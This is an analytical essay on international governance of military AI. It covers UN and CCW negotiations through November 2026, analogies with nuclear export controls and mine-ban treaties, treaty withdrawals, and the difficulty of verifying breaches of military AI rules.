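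All five permanent members of the Security Council have helped to fund the centre, according to the institute's director, Robin Geiss, quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Few military AI projects have the support of the United States, China and Russia at once. But the major powers may support this one because funding a research centre commits a government to very little.

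Geiss also announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and others, due to open on 22 October 2026. ABC News described him as vague about what it would do. That week the institute was consulting companies on voluntary guidelines for industry, a first version of which it had launched with the UN human rights office in February. The idea is that if a company documents its system's limits, a ministry can more easily write a sensible contract and an officer can more easily tell when to distrust the output. UNIDIR (2026) said in its account of the February launch that companies could help develop the guidelines without endorsing them or accepting binding commitments. Asking companies to help write their own standards carries a risk. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) discusses how firms might bend multilateral policy on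 military AI towards their interests.

The centre fits the managerial diagnosis well. A lexicon could reduce arguments over wording, and training could help ministries that don't know how to test. Neither would do much about a government that understands the rule and could follow it but decides not to.

### Two voluntary arrangements outside AI

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has used non-binding export rules for decades. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The members, now 48 governments, agree on guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws. The group has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

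The Nuclear Suppliers Group's early controls did not stop Iraq from buying abroad for its nuclear weapons programme. Chayes and Chayes note that inspectors found the programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and the ability to control exports should have been greatest. Members responded in 1992 by adding controls on equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. They also agreed to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, unless the buyer was one of the five recognised nuclear powers. Germany also tightened its export laws. As the managerial school's theory predicts, governments found a gap in the rules and fixed it, and many exporters adjusted.

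Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were less likely to follow its rules when they had strategic reasons to sell. Russia supplied fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001, citing an exception for safety, despite objections from most other members. China joined the group in 2004 and later supplied two more reactors to Pakistan, which did not meet the group's inspection requirement. China argued that an earlier agreement covered the reactors. The group penalized neither country. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the inspection requirement. Much of the most damaging trade took place outside the group, through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

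The pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests is newer and simpler. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, and the debris forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. The United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct such tests, and more than 30 other governments have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make that promise, with China and Russia voting against and India abstaining.

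None of the states that pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests broke the pledge, at least through 2024. But only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from the ground or a ship, and of those only the United States made the pledge. The other states that made it had never conducted such a test. China, India and Russia made no pledge, but they did not conduct another destructive test in that period either. China had not destroyed a satellite since 2007, fifteen years before the pledge existed. The debris threatens every country's satellites, including those of the country that fires the missile, and this may explain the restraint better than the pledge does.

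A violation would also be obvious, since radars in several countries would track the fragments. The rule bans one visible act, which a state either commits or doesn't. A military AI rule could have the same advantages if it banned something equally visible, but a rule such as "test your software appropriately" has neither advantage.

### Whether signing changes behaviour

Downs and colleagues object that good compliance may only reflect shallow rules. Statistical comparisons have a similar problem, because states that sign may already have been behaving differently from those that don't. The best-known argument about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade without the Fund's approval.

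Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions. Governments were also more likely to comply if others in their region did, and she concluded that concern for reputation explained much of the pattern. In 2005 Jana von Stein replied that the governments that accepted the article may have been more committed to open payments from the start. Economic data don't capture this political will, so she built a statistical model to allow for hidden differences between governments. In her results, accepting the article had little effect of its own.

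Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can attract governments already willing to comply and still hold them to their promise later. They criticised the assumptions in von Stein's model and used matching, comparing signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand. Most of the difference between the two groups remained. But matching can only account for what researchers have measured, and a government's private determination to keep a promise is hard to measure. In a later review of the field, Simmons called the methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect". Signing probably makes some difference in monetary affairs, though how much seems unsettled. Soldiers in combat may respond to promises quite differently from finance ministries.

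Comparing states that endorsed a declaration with those that didn't could easily overstate its effect. Suppose 19 of 20 endorsing states test their targeting software properly, compared with 8 of 20 other states. If 17 of the endorsers and 6 of the others were already doing so before the declaration, each group has improved by two, and the declaration may have had no effect despite the gap of 11.

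The United States would be a poor test of its own Declaration's influence, because the Pentagon had had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012 and updated it in January 2023, a month before the State Department published the Declaration. A better test would be a country that had no testing office when it endorsed the Declaration, set one up soon afterwards, and cited the Declaration in the order that created it. Researchers would then need to compare that country with similar ones that had not endorsed the Declaration, in case all of them were hiring testers because the software had become more dangerous.

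A new office would still be weak evidence if it never stopped anything. The evidence would be stronger if the ministry delayed or cancelled a system its generals wanted because it had failed a test that the country did not require before it endorsed the rules. Budgets, contracts and parliamentary auditors' reports could document this without revealing how the system worked. The hardest evidence to get would come from a war. If an army losing ground kept a useful targeting aid switched off until it had passed its tests, and records showed that commanders had wanted to use it sooner, the rule would have held when the temptation to break it was strongest.

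## The case for leaving enforcement to each state

Several governments with large arms industries see no need for new law on military AI. International humanitarian law already applies to it, and they think each state should enforce that law on its own forces. The argument is over whether states will do so, since few dispute that the law applies. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), including many that want a treaty, agreed that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". The American government called that principle foundational in its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020).

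### How a state would police its own army

Enforcement would start before the army bought the targeting aid. Military lawyers would review how often it mistakes a bakery for an arms depot, and whether an officer using it could tell the difference. They could approve it, reject it, or allow it only away from towns. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews of new weapons, and Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under Pentagon policy.

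If strikes later went wrong, commanders could be prosecuted under the doctrine of command responsibility. It makes a commander criminally liable for war crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. National courts, including courts martial, would try the case. The International Criminal Court can take it if the state is unwilling or unable to act. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the court, although it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

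Leaving enforcement to each state gives investigators better access to evidence than an international agency would have. A military prosecutor can order a headquarters to hand over software logs, test results and officers' messages, but a foreign inspector would be unlikely to see any of them.

National enforcement also penalizes individuals. A colonel who skips the tests might be promoted sooner, but he risks prison, so even a modest chance of a court martial could deter him. But this works only while his government wants the rule kept. If the minister tells him to skip the tests because the army is losing, prosecutors who answer to the same government are unlikely to charge either of them.

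### American objections to a treaty and to UN oversight

American officials have preferred voluntary norms to a treaty under presidents of both parties. In AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021), an American official rejects a binding instrument and offers a non-binding code. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". The outlet described an American fear that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it.

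The fullest recent version of this case is an American working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards (2026) quotes at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The paper argues that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that such rules avoid creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify a treaty. It adds that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy used well can "reduce the risks to civilians".

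The point about civilians is plausible, since a drone that reliably recognises tanks may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage on the same road. But this depends on the drone's reliability, which outsiders would have to take on trust. The argument about speed is weaker, because the same paper proposed five more years of expert work to produce the non-binding text.

American officials also want military practice to help settle what the law requires. The 2020 commentaries recommend clarifying humanitarian law by looking at how armed forces have used autonomous functions. Engineers and officers know things that diplomats don't, but campaigners worry that this approach would let the armies that deploy autonomous weapons first do most to shape the standard for judging them.

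The American objection to centralised control is newer and goes further. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in November 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting with no power to decide anything, so the objection was to where the talks might lead. Klare connects the change in the American vote to President Trump's talk of a race for dominance in AI.

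The United States still supports voluntary norms, since it was offering a non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons as late as November 2026. But it now resists a wider UN process on military AI, even one limited to discussion, and it would find an agency with inspectors much harder to accept.

### Russian and Chinese positions

Russia also maintains that existing humanitarian law is enough. At the November 2026 conference, it cited a paper it had submitted to the CCW in 2024. According to Jurist, Russia argued in that paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. Just before the conference, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), summarising a Reuters report, reported that Russia had not yet published an official position.

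Russia and the United States vote the same way but otherwise behave differently. The United States publishes proposals for what armies should do, and wrote a declaration for other states to endorse. Russia did not endorse it, and much of Russia's resistance has been procedural, including disputes over agendas and who may speak. A government can use such disputes to stop a discussion without having to explain which limits on its weapons it would refuse.

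China is harder to place. It has taken part in UN talks and usually avoids voting against them. In 2018 it told CCW delegates that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout, indiscriminate, able to learn beyond human expectations, and characterized by "impossibility of termination", meaning that nobody could switch them off. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban defined this way would restrict China very little, and the drone that hunts for tanks could easily fall outside it.

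Outside the UN, China supported the first REAIM document in 2023 but not the 2024 Blueprint, and it was not among the 2026 endorsers. Its voting record fits two possible explanations. China may prefer forums where it has a settled role to ones that American allies organise, or it may want to look cooperative while keeping its options open.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). A state that wants to rely on existing law could agree with that. The Assembly voted on the follow-up, resolution 80/58, on 1 December 2025, alongside separate texts on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command systems. The UN's record, *General Assembly Adopts More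 Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, lists the opponents of each. The table adds an October 2026 vote in the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
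| Autonomous weapons, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |

Burundi, Israel and North Korea also voted against the military AI resolution. France and the United Kingdom joined the opponents of the nuclear resolution, which drew more resistance and in which the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are therefore unlikely to want machines to decide, and may have opposed the resolution because they would rather make such promises themselves than have the Assembly demand them.

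UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Speakers described how American forces had used the Maven Smart System to help find targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. Most thought more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to bring ideas for next steps to the General Assembly in the autumn.

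The October vote was about autonomous weapons. In 2025 the Assembly had asked the CCW to finish its preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text was firmer and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support in the committee still rose from 156 states (Stop Killer Robots, 2025, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) to 163, while opposition stayed at five. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. However, an "instrument" can be non-binding, so some of the 163 may not want a treaty.

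### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW dates from 1980 and lets states add protocols on particular weapons, which they last did in 2003. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons without settling whether it would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target", wording the group had provisionally agreed on. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Review Conference, which met from 16 November, then had to decide what to do with their work.

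Governments proposed different timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The United States proposed a five-year timetable for a non-binding text.

Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and on the last night delegates argued for hours over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*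 (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International.

Partway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states on its side. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than Jurist's description of the count as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one. The campaign also counts 130 supporters worldwide, but in its August tally only about 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Many governments apparently favor a treaty in principle more than they favor any particular text.

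The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. They are to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide after the drafting. If the parties still decide by consensus, the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol in 2028, as they blocked a mandate to negotiate one in 2026.

The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, said the deal showed that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. In the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the deal as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

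Some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions secured treaties this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Meanwhile, the countries that prefer national enforcement have it by default until at least 2028.

### The objection that states would judge themselves

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and most of the treaty's supporters accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but object that it was not written for machines that choose targets. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate for binding negotiations, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Existing law has no specific rule on autonomous weapons that target people or on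 systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants both banned.

Supporters of a treaty also worry about gaps in accountability. Suppose the targeting aid marks a bakery as a depot, the officer honestly believes it, and the strike kills twelve people. War crimes usually require intent or something close to it, so the officer has probably not committed one. Command responsibility doesn't help much either, because it makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crime, and there may have been none. The programmer has a decent defence too, having never meant to hurt anyone.

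Military law in many countries punishes negligence and dereliction of duty, so a court martial could convict an officer who signed off on untested software even if no war crime occurred. This is a good reason to keep national courts involved, but they would not help if a government chose not to bring charges.

A 2015 American air strike that involved no AI shows how a state's investigation of its own forces can go. A gunship crew looking for a building held by the Taliban in Kunduz, Afghanistan, attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital by mistake and killed 42 people. The American military investigated, published much of its report and disciplined 16 people, but it brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by an independent international commission, but the United States and Afghanistan did not give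 the consent it needed. The military's conclusion may have been right, but the victims' families had to accept it from the organisation that had bombed the hospital.

Treaty supporters want to keep national reviews. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to draft wording that distinguished measures to prevent harm from states' "legal obligations". It pointed out that weapons reviews are already a legal duty for many states, and said that these measures should carry no less weight than the rest of the text. A treaty could make national reviews stricter by specifying what every reviewer should look for. But a binding treaty without inspectors would leave open whether anyone outside the state would check the reviews.

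### What national records could show

Little public information exists on weapons reviews. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol that contains Article 36, but only a small minority are known to hold reviews regularly, and the article does not require them to publish the results. Australia has run meetings where experts compare how they review autonomous weapons. These meetings may spread good methods, but they provide little evidence of how often a review stops a weapon.

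A count of rejections alone would not show how well a ministry reviews its weapons. If a ministry reviewed 200 systems and rejected none, its lawyers might be approving everything without scrutiny, or its engineers might be fixing problems early because they know a review is coming. The ministry could make a stronger case that its reviews work by publishing the conditions its lawyers imposed, such as a ban on using a drone near towns, and evidence that commanders obeyed them.

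Imported weapons are a better test because several armies may review the same drone. If lawyers in six countries independently set similar limits, that would support the view that existing law is clear enough. If countries at peace restricted the drone and countries at war approved it without conditions, critics would have strong evidence that states judge themselves leniently when the stakes are high.

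Prosecutions are just as hard to interpret. No court appears to have convicted anyone for relying on a faulty AI targeting system, which could mean that such crimes are rare or that nobody is looking for them. To find out which, researchers would need an independent list of suspicious strikes to compare with the cases that armies investigated. National enforcement would look much stronger if prosecutors had opened inquiries into most of the strikes on that list and charged some of the senior officials who approved the software. It would look much weaker if they had charged only junior officers or opened cases only after journalists found the bodies.

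## What a voluntary agency can do about states that stay out or leave

A voluntary agency could let outsiders check how a state reviews its weapons and investigates its strikes, but only if that state agreed. The agency would have some power over its members and almost none over states that never joined. Its power over states that left would depend on the withdrawal clause in its treaty.

### Members

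Suppose the state with the untested targeting aid is a member. The agency asks the state for its test records, receives very few and concludes that the army broke the rule. The agency could publish that finding. It could also suspend some of the state's rights, such as its vote or its seat on the governing board, and stop giving it training, test data or advice.

Suspension may not change a determined government's behaviour. In April 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah. The Assad government still had not resolved the inspectors' doubts about its declared stockpile when it fell in December 2024.

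Cutting off benefits can also drive a member away. On 10 June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended its non-medical aid to North Korea, which was obstructing inspections. Three days later North Korea announced it was leaving the IAEA. The agency maintained that North Korea still had to accept inspections because it remained in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the IAEA had little left to withhold. An agency for military AI would face the same problem with any member that valued its weapons more than the agency's help.

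### States that never join

A voluntary agency can't bind non-members, though the Security Council can. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A non-member can choose to accept a particular obligation in writing. A treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds non-members, if enough states follow it because they think the law requires them to. That usually takes years, and a state that objected consistently while the custom was forming can claim to be exempt.

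The agency could invite a non-member to meetings, offer to visit, or publish what it had learned from open sources, but it couldn't demand test records. If it accused a non-member on the basis of satellite photographs and newspaper reports, that government could easily dismiss the finding.

The economist Scott Barrett thinks the problem of states staying out of a treaty or leaving it deserves more attention than cheating by members. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he points out that a state can leave a treaty by giving proper notice and then owes it nothing further. If a treaty can't discourage states from staying out, it hardly matters how well it punishes members. He also argues that the most a cheating member can credibly do is behave like a non-member, so a penalty that makes non-membership unattractive should also deter smaller breaches.

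Barrett's main example is the Montreal Protocol, whose members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade as well, and he reports that this worked. The threat was believable because the members had their own reason to carry it out. Without trade restrictions, factories making ozone-destroying chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

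Members of a military AI agency could refuse to sell targeting software to outsiders, but they would lose sales. The refusal would have little effect on the United States and China, the most important outsiders, because they develop their own.

### Strict rules and wide membership

Suppose membership is worth 6 to a state and following the rule costs it 4. It gains 2 by joining, so it joins. Now suppose the agency's treaty makes punishment reliable, and the expected penalty for a breach is 16, as in the earlier example of the compliance condition. The state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it would break the rule in wartime, out of desperation or by mistake. The net value of membership becomes

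6 − 4 − (0.3 × 16) = −2.8

and the state stays out. Any advantage it would get from breaking the rule doesn't change this, because it could have the same advantage outside the agency without risking the penalty.

With unreliable punishment, the expected penalty in the earlier example was only 4. Membership would then be worth 6 − 4 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the state would join, but the penalty would not deter it from a breach that it expected to bring a gain of 10. No penalty here would both persuade the state to join and deter that breach, because the state joins only if the expected penalty is below about 6.7 and resists a gain of 10 only if the penalty is above 10.

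A strict agency would also tend to attract the states that least need it. With a penalty of 16, a state joins only if it estimates its own chance of a breach at less than 12.5 percent. Countries that expect to stay at peace could join comfortably, but those preparing for war would have good reason to stay out.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion even when he assumes that members always keep their commitments. In his model, cooperation burdens the country that undertakes it but benefits every country, including those that don't cooperate. Suppose that a country loses 4 by holding back a weapon, and that each country that holds back gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1.5. If three countries hold back, each gets 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. If one of them leaves, the other two would each get 3 − 4 = −1 by continuing, so they stop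 as well. The country that left then gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it would have had by staying.

If ten countries hold back, each gets 11. If one leaves, it gets 13.5. The other nine still get 9.5 each if they keep holding back, so they would rather do that than punish the leaver by abandoning the agreement. The agreement therefore lasts with three members, who gain very little from it, but not with ten, who would gain a lot. Barrett's general result is that a treaty can keep nearly every country in the world cooperating only when the total gains are small.

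The model treats all countries as identical, but governments care a great deal about which other countries have joined. A state bordering Russia would gain far more from Russian restraint than from Portuguese restraint. The model also fits some rules better than others. For instance, states far from a war would gain little if the armies fighting it tested their targeting software.

Negotiators often describe a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. Barrett favours the broad treaty where the total cost of cooperating falls as more countries take part. That may be true of some military AI rules, since an army loses less by giving up a weapon if its enemies do the same. The advantage disappears if those enemies stay out of the treaty.

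The trade-off may be less severe than it looks in the worked example. Reliable penalties might raise the value of membership above 6, because each member could be more confident that its rivals were complying. Research on participation in global treaties has also found that monitoring and enforcement provisions don't seem to keep countries away, while offers of assistance attract them. But those countries may have expected to comply anyway, and a ministry of defence may be warier of inspectors than other ministries.

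*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes from assuming that every member must accept the same policy. For a broad class of problems, it disappears if members can take on different obligations. An agency could ask all its members to name a responsible official and report their testing policies, and let willing members also accept inspections. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is an optional agreement of this kind that gives inspectors wider access. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran signed it and never ratified it. Optional inspections are likely to miss some of the states that other countries most want inspected.

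### What membership could offer

The other way to attract members is to make membership worth more than 6. In the worked example, a state facing a penalty of 16 would join if membership were worth more than 8.8.

The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power, cancer treatment and crop breeding. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives governments that want to import reactors a stronger incentive to let inspectors in, because its members may supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors. The reactors never arrived, and North Korea's later conduct suggests that the offer had not changed what it wanted. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have never joined the treaty, so civilian help was not enough to make them give up the option of nuclear weapons.

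Military AI has no obvious equivalent to the nuclear bargain, in which states receive civilian technology in return for military restraint and a few suppliers control the materials. An army can buy AI software commercially or adapt a model that anyone can download, without an agency's approval. Generals would most like an agency to provide better targeting software, but no leading military power is likely to give that software to an organisation that includes its rivals. An agency that distributed it would also be spreading the weapons it was meant to restrain.

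Membership could also bring more modest benefits. Small armies could use shared test ranges, or images of towns for testing a targeting aid. Member states could agree to buy only from suppliers whose testing the agency had checked, which might appeal to a country that exports drones. Access to advanced chips would be a much larger reward, but the governments that control chip exports would have to offer it, and they may prefer to keep that leverage.

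The agency would also have to offer benefits it could withhold from non-members. Published guidelines and model contracts are useful, but non-members can download them too. They could also use much of the help that the UN's disarmament researchers and the Global Commission on REAIM propose. Such help may improve how armies behave without giving states a reason to join.

### Who has endorsed the REAIM documents

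The REAIM summits give some idea of how many states might join, although a government gives up much less by endorsing a non-binding document than by accepting inspectors. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that more than 50 states endorsed the 2023 document, including the United States and China, and more than 60 endorsed the 2024 one, including the United States but not China.

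At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the document, and neither the United States nor China did. The total had reached 40 by 26 February, when RSIS published its commentary. An undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 names, so ten states joined after the summit. France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members of the Security Council on the list.

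*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report (Waldersee, 2026), cites several delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

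Afina's explanation fits the trade-off between strictness and membership, since the 2026 document was the most detailed of the three and had the fewest endorsers. But it doesn't explain the American decision very well, because the United States had also opposed the UN's much less demanding resolution three months earlier. The United States is only one of the missing endorsers, and China had already dropped out in 2024. At least fifteen other absences remain unexplained, and delay may explain some of them. RSIS notes that the summit took place later than planned and thinks the process lost momentum.

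States also left out the Global Commission's proposal for a permanent dialogue on military AI. RSIS attributes this to the cost of running a new forum. An agency with inspectors would cost much more.

### Leaving

Governments can abandon a non-binding declaration at any time. A treaty normally has a withdrawal clause, and its drafters have to decide how much notice a state must give and whether it may leave during a war. A state that leaves is still responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but the inspectors who might have proved them will usually have left the country.

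The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

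On 10 January 2003, a few weeks after expelling inspectors, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and UN sanctions followed. Inspectors had detected the problem more than ten years before the test, but the treaty still gave North Korea a way to leave.

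The recent European withdrawals are different, because the governments involved had no record of cheating. Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and its exit took effect on 6 March 2025. In its notice, circulated by the United Nations as *Lithuania* (2024), it explained that it had signed early in the hope that every other state in the region would follow. They had not, and Russia was using cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. In *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal*, Sorreta (2025), the Philippine ambassador then presiding over the convention's meetings, called it the first withdrawal from any multilateral treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. He said many people had tried to change Lithuania's mind, but acknowledged that leaving was its sovereign right.

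Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine convention, known as the Ottawa Treaty, after giving notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025. According to the demining charity MAG, the three Baltic states left on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. In its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Poland* (2025), Poland complained that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

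When countries left the Mine Ban Treaty, the remaining members could do very little about it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that they expressed "regret" at their annual meeting, and that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought the wording was too weak. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again.

Both conventions require six months' notice to withdraw. If a state is at war when the six months end, it remains a member until the war is over. This rule stops a government from leaving just when it most wants to use the weapon, but it also gives a government that fears a war a reason to leave early. All five states left the landmine convention while still at peace.

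Ukraine couldn't leave the landmine convention because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, explains that Ukraine wanted the same freedom to use mines as Russia, which never joined. The other members replied that the convention did not allow suspension. Their reply kept Ukraine legally bound, but they had no way to make it comply.

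An agency for military AI would have to choose between similar clauses, and the choice would affect who joined. Suppose the state in the worked example expects that two times out of three it could leave lawfully before it needed to break the rule. Its chance of a punishable breach falls from 30 percent to 10 percent, the value of membership rises to 6 − 4 − 1.6 = 0.4, and it joins. The agency would gain a member that planned to leave before a war. The agency could ask for longer notice, a final inspection, or the return of equipment it had supplied, but each would make joining less attractive. It couldn't take back training or test data.

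### How a small agency might grow

An agency that began with a few willing states might still attract others. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) describe a model in which a small group of members can become a large one over time, provided members cooperate only partially. They also find a trade-off between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and ones that are broad, shallow and short-lived.

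The landmine convention grew quickly. Fifty states attended the October 1996 conference that began the process, and 122 signed the treaty in December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The convention had 166 members before the recent withdrawals and 162 in December 2026. For years, even the major powers that stayed out largely avoided using the mines. Any influence the convention had on them ended with the war in Ukraine, where Russia has used mines on a large scale.

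A rising number of members would therefore be weak evidence that a military AI agency was succeeding. Twenty new members without armed drones would add very little. New members that make or export such weapons would matter more, particularly if they had previously refused to join and now said they wanted the agency's help or access to its members' markets. The ten late endorsements of the 2026 REAIM document aren't that kind of growth, since endorsing it brought no benefit that a government could lose.

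The order in which states join would also matter. Lithuania joined the cluster munitions convention before its neighbours and waited more than fifteen years for them to follow. If rivals such as India and Pakistan joined a military AI agency within a year or two of each other, each would have reason to think it was gaining something from its restraint. The agency would look stronger still if it then ruled against one of them and both stayed.

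## Whether breaches of military AI rules can be detected

An agency can rule against a member only if its inspectors can tell that the member broke the rules. Inspectors could often do this with missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector because their warheads differed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that such methods rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Nobody has an equivalent method for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network, the kind of software that recognises a tank in a video image, reaches its answers, but not yet well enough to settle a dispute between two governments.

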